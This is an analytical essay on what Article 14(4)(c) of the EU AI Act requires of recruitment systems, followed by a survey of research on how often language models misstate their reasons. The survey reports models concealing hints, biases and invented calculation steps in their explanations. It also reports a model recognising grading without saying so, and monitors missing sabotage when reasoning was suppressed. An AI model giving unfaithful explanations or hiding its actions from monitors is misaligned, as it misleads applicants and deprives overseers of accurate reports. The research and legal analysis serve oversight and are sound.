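Article 14(4)(c) does not apply to recruitment systems until December 2027, so no court has yet had to decide what it requires of them. For now, the evidence is the article's wording, the provisions around it, a ruling on a similar right in data protection law, and some unfinished guidance and standards. This evidence rules out some readings of the duty, but it does not settle which of the four views is right.

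### The words of point (c)

"Correctly" implies that an interpretation can be wrong, so a provider can't meet the duty just by making recruiters feel well informed. That counts against explanations that are merely plausible. But the recruiter must correctly interpret the output, and point (c) does not mention the process behind it. A recruiter who takes a score of 62 for a 62% chance of success has plainly misread it. It is less clear whether a recruiter who knows what the score measures but is wrong about its cause has misread it.

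Point (a) fills part of this gap by requiring that overseers be able to understand the system's relevant "capacities and limitations". A general tendency to deduct points for parental leave is surely such a limitation, so a provider that knows of it would have to tell recruiters, whatever point (c) means. Point (a) is less helpful to an applicant if nobody has found the cause of their low score.

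The phrase "interpretation tools and methods" suggests that the drafters expected overseers to have some help beyond the score itself. It could cover a heat map, a counterfactual or a table showing how applicants with similar scores performed. Because "for example" comes before the phrase, no particular tool is compulsory, and supplying one doesn't prove that a provider has complied.

"Available" could refer to the tools in the product or to the tools that exist anywhere. Under the narrower reading, a provider could reduce its duty by supplying no tools, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. Under the wider reading, the duty becomes more demanding as methods improve. Karvonen and colleagues' automated search was cheap, so a provider could hardly argue that present methods cannot test the effect of a career break.

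Finally, providers must enable overseers only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the European Commission's text of Article 14(3) ties oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. These limits might excuse a provider from investigating all 400 scores in depth, but they are a poor excuse for showing recruiters a false reason, because the provider could leave out the paragraph that gives it with almost no effort.

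The article also gives sceptics some support, because paragraph 1 requires systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them. If most trained recruiters misread a system's scores, its provider would struggle to show that it had enabled them to read the scores correctly.

### What the neighbouring provisions add

Several other parts of the Act deal with interpreting or explaining outputs. Article 13 covers transparency towards deployers and lists what the instructions for use must contain. Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities.

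| Provision | What it requires | View it best supports |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(1) | Enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use the system appropriately | Reliance |
| Article 13(3)(b)(ii) and (v) | Accuracy, what may affect it and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups | Reliance |
| Article 13(3)(b)(iii) | Known or foreseeable circumstances in which using the system may create risks | Prediction |
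| Article 13(3)(b)(iv) | Where applicable, the system's technical capabilities to provide information that explains its output | Process |
| Article 13(3)(b)(vii) | Where applicable, information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately | Reliance |
| Annex IV, point 2(e) | An assessment of the oversight measures needed, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs | Sceptical, but weakly |
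| Recital 72 | Deployers should be able to understand how the system works and comprehend its strengths and limitations | Process |
| Article 86 | People affected by certain decisions can obtain an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Process, but indirectly |

Article 13(3) treats explaining an output and interpreting it as separate. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so the drafters evidently accepted that some high-risk systems could not explain their outputs. Overseers of those systems must still be able to interpret the outputs correctly. This separation is the best textual argument for the reliance view.

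A provider that offers explanations also risks breaching Article 13(2), which, as Punzi and colleagues paraphrase it, requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". If the instructions present the paragraph about limited project experience as the reason for the score, and such paragraphs are often wrong, the instructions are incorrect. The provider would then have a problem under Article 13 even if a court adopted the reliance view of Article 14.

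Recital 72 comes closest to the process view, because it refers to understanding "how the AI system works". But recitals only help courts interpret the binding articles and can't create a duty by themselves. Recital 72 also concerns the system in general, and a manual could explain how the software reads CVs and compares them with the job description without explaining why one applicant scored 62.

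Point 2(e) of Annex IV requires the provider to assess which measures recruiters need to interpret scores, and an authority can inspect that assessment. It does not require an experiment showing that recruiters who have those measures interpret scores correctly, which Green, one of the sceptics, would demand.

### Whether "understand" is the wrong word

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026), by a developmental psychologist and two employees of the software company Redpanda, objects to the vocabulary of these provisions. It argues that verbs such as "understand" and "interpret" treat oversight as a relationship "between comprehending minds". Someone can understand a colleague's reasoning by asking about it and drawing on shared experience. The Act uses the same verb for a network with billions of parameters, which nobody can understand in that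 way.

They also expect this vocabulary to shift responsibility from providers to deployers. If the law assumes that deployers understand a system, a bad result looks like the deployer's inattention, and the provider's missing safeguards get less notice. They would replace "understanding" with "verified input-output correspondence", which means tested knowledge of which inputs lead to which outputs and is close to the prediction view.

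The argument is stronger against recital 72 than against Article 14. People interpret thermometer readings and blood tests without assuming the instrument has a mind, and point (a) concerns understanding capacities and limitations, which simple machines such as lifts also have. Article 14 also puts the duty on the provider and requires ways to override and stop the system. But the argument does apply to written reasons, which a recruiter may mistake for a colleague's considered opinion.

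### Is a self-explanation an output or a tool?

The paragraph of reasons could be part of the output or a tool for interpreting it. The Act counts content that the system generates as output, but the provider displays this paragraph to help recruiters understand the score, which is the purpose of an interpretation tool.

Punzi and colleagues' toolkit, a set of questions for recruitment providers, is consistent with both answers. One question lists explanations as an example of what a system's output may include. Another lists feature importance, counterfactuals and examples as interpretability tools. A third is whether a bought-in model writes the explanations and, if so, whether the provider has considered that they may be unreliable.

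If the paragraph counts as output, recruiters must be able to interpret it correctly, which includes knowing when to discount it. A label giving the error rate of the stated reasons could help. The provider would also have to give recruiters another way to interpret the 62, because a paragraph that itself needs so much interpretation is a poor guide to that number.

If the paragraph explaining a score counts as an interpretation tool, the provider is responsible for its quality, because Article 14(3)(a) makes providers responsible for oversight measures built into the product. The instructions must also describe technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. The Act sets no maximum error rate for such tools, but a provider that had never tested its explanatory paragraphs would struggle to argue that they enable anyone to interpret a score correctly.

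Nothing in the Act prevents the paragraph from being both output and a tool. The most sensible reading is that it is output because the system generates it, and also a tool if the provider presents it as one. Otherwise a provider could present the paragraph as an explanation and then, when it proved false, defend it as mere generated text. To avoid responsibility for a tool, the provider would have to label the paragraph on screen as a summary of the CV. A disclaimer in the manual would not be enough if the heading above the paragraph read "Why this score?".

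Testing the tool requires evidence from outside the model's own account. Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that a log in which a model criticises its own answers is not independent evidence about those answers, because the same process produces both. They also reject self-reports as a basis for auditing. That may be too strong, since Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations helped predict models' behaviour slightly better than outsiders' explanations did. An auditor would still have to test the paragraph about our applicant by giving the tool a changed CV.

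### The procedure "actually applied"

The closest ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness insufficient. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people in this position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

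The agency gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The score suggested that her credit was very good, but the actual assessment had led to the refusal. The Vienna court handling the case therefore saw clear signs that the agency's account did not match the facts.

The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. If the real assessment differed from the one described to CK, the agency had to explain how it had reached the real result. The complexity of the system did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The agency also could not just hand over a formula or describe every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The Court's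 press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the duty as showing which personal data the agency used and how.

This strongly supports requiring true explanations and requiring less than a full description of the computation. By the same standard, "without the career break, this applicant would have scored 78" would be a good explanation if someone had run the system and obtained that result. "Limited project experience" would fail because the system did not apply that reason.

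The Court did less to help people check whether an explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving CK her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also proposed giving her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the account. The Court of Justice did not make this list a minimum requirement. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show that information to an authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. A person who receives a true explanation may therefore still depend on someone else to confirm it.

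### How far the ruling reaches recruiters

The judgment interprets the GDPR and does not mention Article 14. The GDPR right belongs to the person affected, and the corresponding duty falls on the organisation that controls the processing of their data, which may not be the company that built the software. The right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and the GDPR's recitals give recruitment without any human intervention as an example.

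A decision can fall under this rule even if a human signs it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it draws strongly on it. Scores that a recruiter almost always follows might therefore fall under the rule. They probably would not if the recruiter reads every CV and decides independently, so better oversight could leave an applicant without the stronger right to an explanation.

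Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of these cases. It applies to decisions that deployers base on the output of most kinds of Annex III system, including recruitment systems. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they have a right to "clear and meaningful" explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

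The employer owes this explanation, which concerns the employer's decision more than the system's calculation. Saying "your score was below our threshold of 65" would tell our applicant almost nothing about how to challenge the decision, though an employer might argue that it is enough. Repeating the false reason about project experience would be worse. The employer could give a better explanation only if the provider supplied one.

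The Court's reasoning could also influence how judges read Article 14. The Court held that people can't effectively contest an automated decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. Similarly, a recruiter can't reverse a deduction for parental leave without knowing about it. Since Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights, a court could conclude that correctly interpreting an output includes knowing the grounds the system actually applied.

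The opposing argument relies on the wording. The GDPR mentions the "logic involved", while point (c) mentions only the output. The legislators who wrote the AI Act knew the older phrase and could have reused it. The ruling therefore makes the process view a more credible reading of Article 14, but doesn't establish it.

### Official guidance

The Spanish agency AESIA gives more specific advice in its guide on human oversight, revised in December 2025. For point (c), the agency recommends moving from general information to particular, adapting the language to the reader, and using counterfactuals. Our provider might first explain what the scores mean, then give this applicant's result in plain words, and then show what would have changed it. In one of AESIA's examples, a system that awards social aid must be able to give families the reasons it refused them and the conditions under which it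 would have accepted them.

The three measures come from a companion guide, AESIA's *Transparency guideline*. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's specialised technical guides to support compliance*, that guide is meant to remove opacity so that the person responsible for oversight has real control. The oversight guide likewise calls for a design that lets people interpret the system's "reasoning mechanisms and results". This wording is closer to the process view, but the oversight guide's advice on point (c) does not include checking that explanations are faithful.

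Counterfactuals come closest to such a check, provided that somebody runs the changed application through the system. A language model can write "with two more projects, this applicant would have scored 75" without running anything, so a provider could follow the advice to use counterfactuals and still show recruiters a false one.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) deal with which systems are high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues noted in May, in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026), that guidance on how to comply with the requirements was still to follow.

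### The draft standard on human oversight

Technical standards may eventually matter more to providers than any of this guidance. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting them at the Commission's request, and the one on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page by the German standards body DIN, gives 7 August 2026 as the draft's publication date and 7 October as the end of the public enquiry.

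DIN sells the full text from €105.20 and publishes the table of contents openly. Clause 5.6, "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools", has one part on support for the people who interpret outputs and another on their training material. The clause takes up less than two pages, so it is unlikely to go into much detail. Its headings don't show whether providers must check that explanations are true. The clause before it includes a part on testing for automation bias, which is closer to what sceptics want.

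Once the Commission has reviewed a harmonised standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on standards, authorities then bear the burden of proving otherwise. If clause 5.6 requires interpretation support but no check that it is accurate, a provider could show recruiters false explanations and still benefit from the presumption.

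The draft does not have this effect yet. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up six of the most delayed drafts by publishing them directly after a positive enquiry vote, with a target of finishing in the last quarter of 2026. A published standard would still have to pass the Commission's review.

### When the model comes from another company

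Punzi and colleagues' toolkit contains 488 questions to help a provider that builds on another firm's language model gather evidence of compliance. Four of them concern point (c):

- which information and tools help overseers interpret outputs;
- how overseers learn to interpret outputs and explanations;
- whether a bought-in model generates the explanations, and how the provider deals with the risk that they are unreliable;
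- which other explanation methods the provider could adopt.

The toolkit asks about tools because recruiters should understand why a candidate received a score, so that they can detect errors and biased reasoning. The academics and bank staff who wrote it are applying the process view to a duty whose wording leaves the matter open. Their questions on Article 13 go further. One is whether the information given to deployers accurately reflects the process that generated the output, and how the provider verified this. Another is whether the instructions describe how the provider checked that its interpretability techniques are faithful. The text of Article 13 mentions neither check, but a provider that could answer both questions would be well placed under any of the four views.

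The firm that made the language model may not supply much of the evidence. Under Annex XII of the Act, it only has to give companies that build on its model high-level information about the model, its development and the origin of its data. Annex XI requires more, including detailed specifications, training methods and the reasons for important design choices, but the firm has to give this only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The Commission's voluntary code of practice largely follows the same division, and trade secrets can restrict disclosure further.

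Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the recruitment provider needs. A small software company may have little bargaining power. The AI Office is supposed to help by recommending voluntary contract terms, but Punzi and colleagues note that it has not yet published any.

However, more documents would only partly solve the problem. A full description of the training data might suggest that the model is likely to penalise career breaks, but it wouldn't show whether a career break lowered this applicant's score. To find that out, the provider needs to experiment on the model, which it can do even if the model is closed. Punzi and colleagues include tests that remove parts of a CV in their list of evidence the provider could collect. If the model is open, the provider can also examine its internal calculations.

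When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary. A recruitment provider that receives only a summary can't check whether the summary left out a sentence about parental leave. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can read everything the model writes, but the chain of thought may still omit the deduction.

The supplier may also change the model, and earlier tests would then be weak evidence of how it performs. The paragraphs may become less faithful even if the scores stay about as accurate. The provider should therefore use its contract to secure a fixed version of the model, or at least advance notice of changes and time to repeat its tests. If it can get neither, it could choose another model or stop showing recruiters reasons it cannot check.

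## How often language models misstate their reasons

A provider deciding whether to show recruiters a model's reasons needs to know how often those reasons are false. Researchers test this in three main ways. They plant something in the prompt that sways the answer and check whether the model mentions it. They edit the model's written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. They also trace the computation inside the model and compare it with the model's own description. The rates vary widely, partly because models differ and partly because the tests measure different things.

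### Planting a hint

Most of the published rates come from hint tests, which work as follows:

1. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer.
2. The researcher asks again, adding a hint that favours another option, such as a professor's supposed opinion.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, the researcher assumes that the hint caused the switch.
4. A person or a second model reads the chain of thought and decides whether it admits the hint's influence.

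The acknowledgement rate is the share of switched answers for which the chain of thought mentions the hint's influence. In recruitment, the hint could be a hiring manager's note suggesting a low score. A chain of thought that discussed only the CV would then fail Barez and colleagues' completeness condition.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

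*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint to test reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that an explanation is complete.

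### Twelve models and six kinds of hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave a similar test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. The models came from nine developers and had between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. Five of the hints added text, and together they changed 10,276 answers. The sixth only rearranged the options and changed 186 answers, so Young left it out of the main results.

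Claude Sonnet 4 then read the chains and judged whether each one relied on the hint to reach its answer. As a check, Young used a second method that searched the chains for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
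| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question's data gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The models were most likely to acknowledge using hints that involved cheating and least likely to acknowledge following an answer they had supposedly given earlier. The acknowledgment rate, as measured using Claude Sonnet 4, ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. Two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

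The two methods disagree most about the professor, probably because they count different things. A chain might note that a professor favours C, work through the question and choose C. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 counts it only if the chain appears to depend on the professor's view. The same difference would matter to a recruiter, because "the file contains a note from the hiring manager" is a weaker statement than "I lowered the score because of the note".

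In the published figures, the ranking of the models changes with the method used, although Young writes that it stays stable. Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's count and first by the second method, with 98.9%. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth. A provider that used one ranking to choose a model could therefore pick one that ranks poorly on the other.

The wording of the hints also matters. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of Young's hints, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests three reasons: more explicit hints, possible changes to the model since the earlier test, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

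All these rates exclude answers that the hint did not change. By Claude Sonnet 4's count, the models followed the hint without acknowledging it in 3,115 of the 29,880 answers to questions with one of the five text hints, or about one in ten. This lower rate is a better guide to how often a reader of these answers would miss the hint's influence, while the higher rates better show how far a chain of thought can be trusted once something has swayed the model.

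### What the final answer leaves out

A reasoning model produces two texts, the chain of thought and the final answer. The paragraph that our recruiter reads would normally be part of the final answer, and the recruiter might never see the chain. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hint, using 10,506 answers from the same 12 models:

| Words connected with the hint appear in | Answers | Share |
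|---|---|---|
| Both the chain and the final answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| The chain only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| The final answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Models again differed greatly. The hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the final answer for 19.6% of Qwen3.5-27B's responses and 94.7% of Step-3.5-Flash's. No hint appeared in any of the 819 final answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model.

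These figures make the final answers look more misleading than they were. Young read more than 60 cases and found that, where models left out the hint most often, the final answer was usually just a letter such as "C". Such an answer omits the hint but makes no false claim about what caused it. The keyword search is also crude, because its list for one hint included "consistent" and its list for another included "evaluation", words that a long chain of thought might easily contain for other reasons.

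A few of the cases were much worse. In one, the question concerned diabetes and urinary catheters, and the hint pointed to a medically wrong option. DeepSeek-R1's chain included the point that high blood sugar encourages bacteria, which supported a different option. Its final answer was still the hinted option, justified by an argument about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the chain. A recruitment system could similarly follow a manager's note and then justify the score with an argument about project experience.

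In such a case the provider could discover the problem by comparing the paragraph with the chain. That wouldn't work for the 11.8% of answers where neither text contained any of the keywords.

### Removing steps from the reasoning

Other researchers, such as Lanham and colleagues in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), change the written reasoning itself by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. If a model gives the same answer however its reasoning is changed, the reasoning probably did not determine the answer. In Lanham and colleagues' tests, the effect of these changes varied considerably between tasks.

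Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a simple version to 16 models, including several that companies offer only as a paid service. They asked each model to reason step by step and split its reasoning into sentences. They then deleted one sentence at a time, showed the model the question with the remaining sentences, and asked for an answer. Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer. They also showed the model the question with only one of the sentences. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that produce the original answer in this way. Their overall score combines the two:

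$$\text{score} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

Suppose a chain has six sentences. Deleting either of two sentences changes the answer, and only one sentence is enough to produce the answer by itself. The score is then 2/6 × 5/6, or about 0.28. Scores range from near 0, when the individual sentences hardly matter, to near 1, when the model needs nearly all of them.

Each model had up to six tasks. The results for judging whether film reviews were positive and for solving school mathematics problems include:

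| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| Grok-4 reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

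Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of these models write "decorative" reasoning. They attribute the high necessity of o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models to training that rewards successful reasoning. They classify Kimi-K2.5's mathematics separately because the model solved 2% of problems without written reasoning and 96% with it, although deleting any one sentence rarely mattered.

The low figures are weaker evidence of false explanations than the word "decorative" suggests. After a sentence is deleted, the model still has the question and can answer it again. If we delete "the applicant has completed only one project" from a chain about our applicant, the CV still lists one project, so the model may still output 62 even if that fact did lower the score.

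Basu and Chakraborty consider a related objection, that a model may have several independent routes to its answer. They calculate that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 such routes to explain a necessity of 0.1%, which they call implausible. But this assumes that deleting a sentence blocks one of the routes, whereas a single route straight from the question to the answer would remain after any deletion.

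A different problem is that a scoring error may have inflated the high figures. A film review is either positive or negative, so random guessing would match the model's original answer about half the time. When o4-mini was given a review and one sentence of its reasoning, it matched only 1.6% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the software counted empty or unreadable replies as changed answers, which would lower the match rate and inflate necessity. Basu and Chakraborty report a similar fault in how the software read answers on a news task, and correcting it reduced Claude Opus's necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

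One of the smaller experiments is more relevant to hiring. It used short reviews written to contain either one clear signal or several conflicting ones, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. With conflicting signals, Claude Opus's necessity rose from 3% to 35% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 8% to 28%. Most CVs also contain conflicting signals, so a recruitment model may depend on its written reasoning more than the results for ordinary film reviews suggest.

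### Tracing how a model added 36 and 59

Hint tests and step removal use only a model's inputs and outputs. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59. They identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that represent something recognisable, and traced how these features affected one another and the answer.

The model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated the size of the sum, using a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other worked out the last digit from a memorised pattern, that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. Together, the two routes gave 95.

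When asked how it got 95, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens. The model had not used that method. Its training text contains many descriptions of carrying digits, and a model can learn to repeat them without adding that way. Training text also contains much advice on how recruiters should weigh degrees and experience, so a recruitment model asked how it judged a particular CV could instead give a sensible account of how people judge CVs.

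Lindsey and colleagues also gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. According to Barez and colleagues, the model wrote out a calculation that included an intermediate value of 0.8 and ended in 4. Tracing showed it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen 0.8 because it would lead to 4. The written calculation therefore contained an invented step, which is worse than leaving something out.

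Tracing can show that a particular description is false, but each case takes a lot of work. These examples don't show how often models misdescribe their calculations.

Developers have begun to report similar checks in system cards, the documents they publish about testing a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. According to a summary by the company Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model had recognised it was being graded. In coding exercises that were easy to cheat on, Anthropic found such signs in about 24% of training episodes, and the model almost never mentioned being graded in its reasoning. In real use the figure was about 3%.

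The same summary supports METR's argument that incomplete reasoning can still be useful for monitoring. In a software test that resembled real use, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught every sabotage attempt. When an added instruction stopped the model from describing what it was doing, the monitor missed 9.2% of attempts.

### Does leaving out a hint make an explanation false?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that an incomplete explanation is not necessarily false, and they support this with several experiments. They first repeated the usual test on three small models, with three kinds of hint. By this measure, at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful in every setting. They then examined the chains in other ways.

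Researchers first replaced each chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had contributed to the original answer, whether or not it mentioned the hint. The answer changed for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful chains in many settings, and for 60% in one. The researchers also altered models' parameters to make them "unlearn" a single reasoning step. For one of the models, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer.

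Their finding that repeated answers often mention the hint at least once depended on the model and the hint. With the professor's opinion as the hint, the chance of at least one mention reached nearly 90% for 16 chains from Gemma 3 4B, although it stayed below 50% for the other two small models. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign that many chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would already be:

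$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

So even with a rate of nearly 90%, someone who reads only one chain of thought could still miss the professor's influence about seven times in eight. Extra chains made little difference in the small models for the other two hints, which were a hidden tag and a pattern of marked answers.

Their most interesting evidence concerns how the hint affects the answer. They took a chain that the model had written after seeing the hint, made sure that it did not mention the hint, and attached it to the original question without the hint. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then:

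$$\text{effect through the chain} = p(\text{no hint, hinted chain}) - p(\text{no hint, ordinary chain})$$

For the professor hint, this effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The chain therefore helped determine the answer, rather than only justifying it afterwards. In recruitment, a career break could lead a model to emphasise how few projects an applicant has, and that passage could then lower the score. The explanation would include a real cause of the score but omit the career break that led the model to emphasise it.

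The researchers' own test relied on a model that was poor at judging whether chains of thought mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the mentions that were there. The researchers repeated two of their tests on chains that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions. They also repeated much of the work on two larger models, with broadly similar results.

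Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but argue that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. Both points are reasonable. A 25% acknowledgement rate means that, when a hint changed the answer, three in four chains of thought did not reveal this. It doesn't mean that 75% of a model's stated reasons are false.

### Hiring and lending decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real CVs and asked whether to interview each applicant. They changed the applicant's name to suggest a different race or gender and left the qualifications alone. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

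In a simple version of the hiring task, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black applicants over white applicants and women over men. Some models also responded to indirect clues, such as membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college.

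Karvonen and Marks then searched the models' reasoning for any mention of race or gender and had GPT-4o read it too, but found none. They looked especially closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which selected Black and female applicants for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often in one setting. Changing the applicant's name reversed its decision on 63 CVs, yet its reasoning never mentioned race or gender in those cases. The instruction not to discriminate may have made it less likely to mention them, but many employers would include the same instruction.

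These researchers chose in advance to test the influence of race and gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for influences nobody has suggested. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes attributes that might matter. The system then writes two versions of each application that differ in one attribute, and the model under test decides on both. The system counts an attribute as an influence if significantly more decisions change in one direction than in the other. It reports the influence as unmentioned if the model's reasoning cites the attribute in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

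They tested seven models on job, loan and university applications. All seven had at least one unmentioned influence. Some of the larger ones were:

| Decision | Model | Version the model favoured | Difference in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | Claude Sonnet 4 | Female applicant | 5.1 points |
| Job interview | QwQ-32B | Black applicant | 5.1 points |
| Job interview | QwQ-32B | Speaks Spanish | 4.0 points |
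| Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | Ethnic minority applicant | 6.0 points |
| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | Proficient English | 4.8 points |
| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | Formal writing | 4.4 points |
| University place | QwQ-32B | Female applicant | 6.0 points |

The results for English fluency and formal writing matter because a human auditor might not think to test either factor. A lender that favours fluent English could disadvantage people from some ethnic groups without using ethnicity.

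Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It treated the applicant's level of debt as insurmountable in the rejection, but as outweighed by good credit in the approval. Neither explanation mentioned religion. A loan officer who saw only one of the explanations would have no reason to doubt it.

Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. Religion may not have caused the change in all of the other 87.6%. The size and statistical significance of the effect imply that roughly 350 decisions changed, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. If the 130 were due to chance or small differences in wording, about 130 of the 220 probably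 were too. Religion would then have decided only about 90 cases, and leaving it out of the rest would be accurate. But 12.4% of 350 is about 43, so even if every mention fell among those 90, the model failed to mention religion in more than half of them.

The system can also miss false explanations. It counts any discussion of an attribute as a mention, even a statement that the attribute is irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast often discussed applicants' backgrounds and sometimes added that they had no bearing on the loan. If a background did affect the decision, that explanation would be false rather than incomplete, but the system would not report it. When the researchers planted biases and told the model to hide them, the system found 85% of them.

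The individual figures are uncertain because the rewritten applications may differ in more than the intended attribute, and the 95% confidence interval includes zero for a third of the reported influences. The overall pattern is more convincing because similar results for gender and ethnicity appeared in different models and in all three kinds of decision.

### Unequal explanations

An explanation can also treat people unfairly without being false. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) asked five models to explain decisions about jobs, medical urgency, credit and legal risk. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in a demographic detail, usually a name. Each prompt stated the decision, so the model only had to justify it.

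Across 400 pairs, the two explanations differed in length by an average of 30 words, and by 13.5 words in the typical pair. They also differed in tone, reading difficulty and the number of qualifications such as "may" or "perhaps". The length differences were 5.9 times larger for Qwen3 32B than for Llama 3.3 70B.

Veldanda reports that all of these differences are statistically significant, but the test is easy to pass. It checks only whether the typical size of the differences, ignoring direction, is greater than zero, which would be true of almost any two separately written texts. A better comparison would include pairs of names from the same group, to show how much explanations vary when the applicant's group stays the same.

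Even a better version of this experiment would measure whether explanations are unequal, not whether they are unfaithful. The models were explaining decisions they had not made, so they could not misstate their own reasons. The two faults can occur separately. A recruitment system might give every rejected applicant an equally detailed and polite explanation that conceals a deduction for parental leave. Another might give men three true reasons and women only one. An employer that sends applicants such explanations should check for both faults.

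### Applying the results to a recruitment system

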